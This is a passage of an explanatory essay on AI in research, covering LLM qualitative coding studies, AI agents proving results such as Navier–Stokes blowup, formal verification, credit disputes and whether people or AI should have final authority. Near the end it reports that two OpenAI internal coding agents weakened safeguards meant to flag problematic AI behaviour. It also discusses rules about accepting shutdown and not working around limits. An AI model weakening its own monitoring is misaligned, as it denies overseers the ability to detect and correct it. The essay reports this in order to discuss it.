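The errors were not spread evenly. The codebook told coders to choose "inclusivity" when discrimination kept someone from a service such as medical treatment. Of 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely, six often chose the denied service instead. An aid agency might then send more medicine to a clinic that was turning people away. Only 19 of the 150 statements concerned discrimination, so a model could get four of them wrong and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy. (Marston and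 colleagues work with KoboToolbox, which offers AI coding, and Claude wrote the statements, so real interviews may be harder.)

A larger codebook leaves more to interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models apply 72 labels to 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI platform. The people's labels had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.52 with each other but only 0.30 with the models'. By the usual standard, the models did much worse. But the people had discussed borderline cases in three rounds of training, so some of their agreement may reflect shared habits.

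An education researcher then compared pairs of labellings without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher had a clear preference, they chose the person's labelling 265 times and the model's 250 times. They preferred Claude Opus 4.8's labelling to a person's 59 per cent of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only 37 per cent of the time.

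The results also varied by label. When only one side had applied "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the expert endorsed 65 per cent of the models' uses and 23 per cent of the people's. For "Tiered Scaffolding" (adjusting support to pupils' levels), the expert endorsed 27 per cent of the models' uses and 86 per cent of the people's. Liu and colleagues think models do poorly with such labels because the teacher's purpose is implied. They relied on one expert and accept that another might have sided with the human coders. Even so, their result is a good reason not to treat human agreement as the truth.

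The closest comparison for reflexive analysis is *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, by Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026). They had interviewed 31 disabled university students about support from a robot and a voice assistant. A researcher with expertise in disability analysed the interviews, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately analysed them using the same six-phase method. Agreement between the two sets of themes was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. The human analyst had a theme about power and control, but Claude's analysis spread those passages across three other themes.

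There was no second human analyst, so nobody can say whether 0.23 is low for this kind of work. The individual codes are more revealing:

| What the student described | Human's code | Claude's code |
|---|---|---|
| Worry that robots might be sexist, racist or ableist | Concern over ableism and other biases | Concern about AI bias and discrimination |
| Hand movements that were overwhelming "for someone who has anxiety" | Anxiety could be exacerbated | Excessive hand movement overwhelming for anxious users |
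| A robot that did not let the student continue with questions | Lifelike | Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking |

In the first row, Claude's code omits the student's own word for prejudice against disabled people, even though the study is about disabled people. Markelius and colleagues reasonably call this sanitising. The errors over discrimination in the refugee statements are similar, since in both cases a model replaced a specific injustice with something more general or more practical.

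Their other criticisms are less convincing. They fault the second code for turning one student's anxiety into a claim about anxious users, but the student had also spoken of "someone who has anxiety". In the third row, Claude's code seems closer to the complaint than the human's. One researcher rated only Claude's codes, for six passages, and knew Claude had written them. A blind comparison like the one by Liu and colleagues might have produced more mixed results.

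### When the AI proposes the themes first

If the researcher starts by asking an AI system for themes in the interview about the later start, it might reasonably suggest those in the middle column:

| Pupil's words | Proposed theme | Question the researcher might have asked alone |
|---|---|---|
| "I get my brother up and walk him to school first" | Family responsibilities | Who gained the extra time? |
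| "I don't mind" | Acceptance of the change | Is that true? |
| "I just used to be the first one in" | Punctuality | What has the pupil lost? |

The system can apply these themes to all sixty interviews in minutes. If it finds nine other pupils who now take a brother or sister to school, the researcher learns that the first pupil is not unusual. A tired reader might have missed that pattern.

The loss is harder to see because most of the proposed themes are accurate. "Family responsibilities" fits the passage, so the researcher has no obvious reason to reject it and may never ask who gained the time. The researcher could have written that theme before meeting the pupil, but the idea that the school's extra hour went to the pupil's family came from the interview. The first suggestion also anchors the researcher's interpretation.

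In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) studied three experienced researchers who used a purpose-built GPT tool to analyse interviews about teacher education in Ghana. The researchers changed, deleted, rejected, added to and commented on the tool's codes, often because these were too literal or had lost the emotion in what someone said. They found codes in the interviewees' own words the most reliable. But the researchers did not analyse the same interviews without the tool, so the study cannot show which themes they would have developed by themselves.

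The researcher could instead read the sixty interviews first, write down a theme in a dated note, and then ask the system for passages that contradict the theme. The note would show which ideas came before the system's, and the researcher would keep much of the benefit of the search. However, this reading is the work the system was supposed to save.

### Illusions of understanding

The researcher who accepts "family responsibilities" may feel that they understand the pupils well. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three ways in which scientists who trust AI tools can overestimate what they know:

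- The illusion of explanatory depth is believing that one understands something more deeply than one does.
- The illusion of exploratory breadth is believing that one is considering every testable hypothesis, when one is considering only those that AI tools can test.
- The illusion of objectivity is believing that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents all of them, when it carries those of its training data and developers.

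Messeri and Crockett think scientists are more vulnerable to overestimating their own understanding when they treat AI as a collaborator and not just a tool, which is a reason for caution about Chan's choice of word. More accurate models would not remove the problem, because a researcher can read a faultless summary of sixty interviews and still overestimate how well they understand the pupils. Messeri and Crockett do not oppose all use of AI in research. Their larger worry is about "monocultures", in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest, and scientists produce more but understand less.

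There is now some evidence linking AI use to narrower research. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But AI use was also associated with a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

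This fits the prediction but is weak evidence about interviews. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and come from six fields, including physics, biology and medicine. Much of the AI in them was therefore not a language model. Scientists may also choose AI for topics that already have plenty of data, which would explain part of the pattern. The study counts topics and does not measure how well anyone understood them.

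In qualitative coding, Liu and colleagues found that five models mostly agreed with each other more than with people, and the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. Thirty-two per cent of the labels that the human coders used appeared in none of the models' coding. Some of those labels were probably mistakes, but a field that relied on such models would lose the good ones too.

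An AI system can help each researcher find more themes while reducing the total number they find as a group. Suppose three researchers working alone each find six themes, two that they all share and four that are unique to each of them. Together they have 14 different themes. With the same AI system, each finds eight, but six come from the system and are the same for all three, and only two are unique to each researcher. Each researcher has gained two themes, but the group now has only 12. The new themes that AI systems contributed in other studies are therefore evidence of a benefit to individual researchers, but they do not show that a whole field would find more themes.

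Karhu and colleagues also expect the choice of methods to narrow. AI speeds up codebook research more easily than reflexive research, and researchers are under pressure to publish, so they may increasingly ask questions that a codebook can answer. With a codebook, the researcher could quickly report how many of the sixty pupils mention family duties, but someone would first have to think of asking who gained the extra hour.

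## What is left for human judgement when AI does the research?

When AI agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics in September 2026, much of what people did was choose the question. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents running on an internal model proved in about 88 hours that it can. Another of the company's models then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

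Agents also do a growing share of everyday research at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate for March was 23 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems, but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from below 1 per cent in February.

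OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If agents always completed 60 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, raising the share of routine tasks from 26 to 72 per cent would double the overall completion rate from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models.

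METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

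People still intervene often in the longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, over the six months before OpenAI's September report. High-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did.

### What people did in three cases

OpenAI's staff began the Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. They set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier questions. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can blow up.

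Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier questions, which concerned fluids without viscosity (internal friction). The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the new result. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

That choice of target is the clearest human judgement in the account, and it proved a good one, though nobody tested whether an AI system would have chosen equally well. Celik and Al-Hashimi also credit the researchers with consolidating the agents' intermediate findings, but the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to do this. They could hardly have read everything themselves, because the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or more than eight a second.

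In October, people became involved in a result about two computing problems after an AI system had found the proof. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The best methods took time roughly proportional to n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and most specialists believed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a proof, found by an internal Anthropic model, that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

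For a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. The result matters because other problems depend on it. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, 15 to 20 problems either all have a faster method of this kind or all lack one.

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams fixed three weaknesses in the model's proof: it derived results from scratch that it could have cited, left out many citations, and gave only a method that relied on random choices. They also extended the proof to a problem that may be harder and tried to make it readable for non-specialists. Their work shows that experts can still add a lot to an AI proof, but simplifying proofs may not remain a human speciality. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for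 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month, and AI has already helped with at least one new exposition.

Vassilevska Williams has since argued that the internal model was unnecessary. A doctoral student had tried the same approach with her on some related conjectures and written up the failed attempts by March 2023. Given those notes and two relevant papers, other Claude models could reach the result in two simple prompts. This suggests the field was already close to the result, but she picked the papers after seeing the answer, and knowing which ones to pick may have been the hard part.

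The third case concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium problem. Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The computer had already checked the individual steps, so the experts' judgement was most useful on questions that such a check does not settle.

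### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean can check a proof only against the statement someone has encoded, so somebody has to confirm that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this the crucial part of verification that people still have to do.

A small omission from a formal statement can change the problem. In 3SUM, the three numbers must come from different places in the list. If the formal statement left this out, a program could use the same zero three times, and any list containing a zero would count as having a solution. A proof about that easier problem could be correct without proving anything about 3SUM.

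The word "smooth" matters in a similar way in the Navier–Stokes problem. By 2023 the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a frictionless fluid can blow up under an outside force that isn't smooth. They added infinitely many layers of flow. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was no longer smooth. The prize problem requires a smooth force, so a formal statement that omitted this condition would have left out the main remaining difficulty.

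Even when the right statement has been proved, someone has to interpret it. The Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's agents proved blowup with such a force. Blowup without an outside force is a stronger theorem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof of it on 20 November, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A reader who saw only "Navier–Stokes solved, checked by computer" in September could easily have confused the two theorems.

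AI systems can help check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much time computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed version, and that OpenAI's machine-checked theorem was weaker than the one it had announced. The weaker theorem is still true, but a careful reader, human or AI, has to notice that it differs from the announced one.

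This leaves people with less to do than it might seem, since a model may well spot a missing condition sooner than a tired mathematician. But somebody must first decide what the problem is, and if people posed it, they are the authority on that.

### Who deserves the credit?

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced results on related fluid equations about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Rumours about their work had prompted OpenAI's effort, though they had not solved a Millennium problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to that unpublished work.

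OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication. The company first said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that the pair reached one of the frictionless results first, and it does not intend to claim the prize.

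The rumour may have mattered even if no data leaked. A company that hears a famous problem has been solved learns that such problems are within reach, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars after hearing the rumour. Mathematicians have no settled rule for how much credit a rumour deserves. Researchers' more urgent worry, raised in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), is whether they can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work.

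Both groups also owed a great deal to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. The Yang–Mills committee made a similar complaint about OpenAI's other proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) say that the earlier human work behind it did not receive proper credit.

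An AI system could probably trace the history of an idea through the literature better than any committee. But giving credit also means deciding which contributions deserve it, such as devising a method, completing the proof or making it readable. Mathematicians use credit to decide whom to hire and honour, so they have a reason to set those standards themselves, even if AI traces the ideas.

### Who should have the last word?

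People who expect AI to keep improving disagree about who should decide. The table applies three common positions to the research on school hours, assuming an AI system that judges better than any person involved.

| Position | Does the evidence show that later starts help? | Should this school start later? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge, even at a cost | The researcher decides, with the system's advice | The school board decides |
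| Keep people for aims and values | The system decides, once people have said what counts as helping | The board says how much marks, sleep and family life matter, and the system picks the time |
| Let authority follow competence | The system decides | The system decides |

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct takes the first position. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if the researcher's library cannot supply one of the forty papers, the system would have to report a gap, even if it could complete the summary with a pirated copy. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time, but plans to use a revised version to guide development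 from 2027.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

Even if people decide only the aims and values, they need to stay involved in the research, because the aims are hard to separate from the work. OpenAI's staff settled on Navier–Stokes only after seeing what the agents had done with an easier problem. In the research on school hours, whether to count attendance as achievement decides what "helping" means, though it looks like a technical detail. People who set the aims at the start and then left would miss most such choices.

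Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla propose letting authority follow competence in parts of medicine. This works best where someone can measure competence, which is much harder for a question such as whether a hypothesis deserves a year's work. A competent agent may also be untrustworthy. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A more skilful agent could weaken such safeguards more effectively.

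The argument became public in November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

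Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

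Both accounts could be accurate, since employees may hold views their chief executive rejects. Amodei's distinction is good because a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anybody. It is less helpful for cases in between, such as a system that chooses which research a country funds. That system is completing a task, but it also affects what the country will know in twenty years.

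### Reasons that depend on people being better

The most familiar reason for keeping human judgement is that people catch mistakes an AI system misses, and it holds wherever they do. The reason gets weaker as AI improves, because a person and an AI working together already tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better at the task than the person.

Expert intuition about what is likely to be true seems no safer. An old draft published on Computational Complexity explained why 3SUM probably had no faster method, partly because many people had looked for one and failed. That was sensible evidence when only people were looking. Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up.

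Margondai and colleagues list other human advantages, including staying reliable over long projects, handling novel problems and knowing when one is wrong. Much of their evidence comes from tests between 2023 and 2025, and the Navier–Stokes proof is hard to reconcile with a lasting human lead on novel problems. Their main conclusion has held up better. They argue that people should redesign their role around specifying, verifying and overseeing the work instead of defending the role they had. But AI systems can take over much of the verifying, so this role may not last either.

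Another reason to keep judgement with people is distrust of an AI system's aims, since a system may be better than people at everything and still have the wrong aims. This reason could also weaken if developers found a reliable way to show what a system will do with its authority.

### Reasons that would survive a better AI

Even if an AI system judged more accurately than people on every question and had no hidden aims, four reasons for human judgement might remain: legitimacy, understanding, responsibility and learning.

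Legitimacy is about who has the right to decide for others. A later school start may give one pupil more sleep and leave another to walk a younger brother to school. Even if the AI system predicted every effect correctly, the families could fairly claim a say in how to weigh them. Legitimacy is a strong reason to keep human judgement in decisions that burden people, but a weak reason to have people check a proof, because verifying a theorem by machine takes away nobody's rights.

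Legitimacy also requires more than having a human in charge. People chose to spend millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, but they were employees of one company, and nobody outside it had a say. Conversely, a community could legitimately vote to let an AI system set its school timetable, provided the community could take the decision back and understood enough to know when it should.

Understanding matters most where it is the purpose of the work. The Navier–Stokes blowup has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so its value lies largely in what people learn about the equations. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". If the point was for people to know why the hypothesis fails, that work is unfinished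 even if the proof is certain.

But wanting to understand a result is not a reason to produce or approve it oneself. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", yet an AI system might eventually explain its proofs better than a specialist. Where the aim is practical, people may reasonably settle for less understanding. For example, a patient might prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a well-understood one that doesn't work.

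People also remain responsible for the research, because journals, courts and employers can impose consequences on them but not on an AI system, which is why research journals bar AI systems from authorship. How much judgement this responsibility requires depends on how else the work can be verified. A mathematician who has confirmed that a formal statement is the right one can answer for a machine-checked theorem without following every step. Nobody can rely on a checker in this way to answer for a summary of forty papers, because no checker can show that its interpretations are sound.

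Someone must also be able to ask questions, because keeping people responsible inside a company does little for outsiders who never see what those people knew. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions, which is better than silence, but its readers cannot check the reasoning themselves.

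Learning is probably the easiest reason to overlook, because its benefits come later. Terence Tao calls problems like Navier–Stokes "lighthouses" that attract human scientists' efforts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Students can still learn from a problem that AI has solved, just as they learn from theorems other people proved. But they may have less reason to spend years on an open problem if they expect agents to solve it in a week.

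Those years can also train the researcher. Vassilevska Williams and the doctoral student failed to refute the related conjectures they were working on, but the work left her familiar with the approach that Claude later used, so she could recognise it, simplify it and explain where it came from. If AI systems always judged better than people, society might not need such experts for accuracy, but it would still need some people with that training to decide whether a formal statement is the one they meant, teach others what a proof shows, and answer questions about it.
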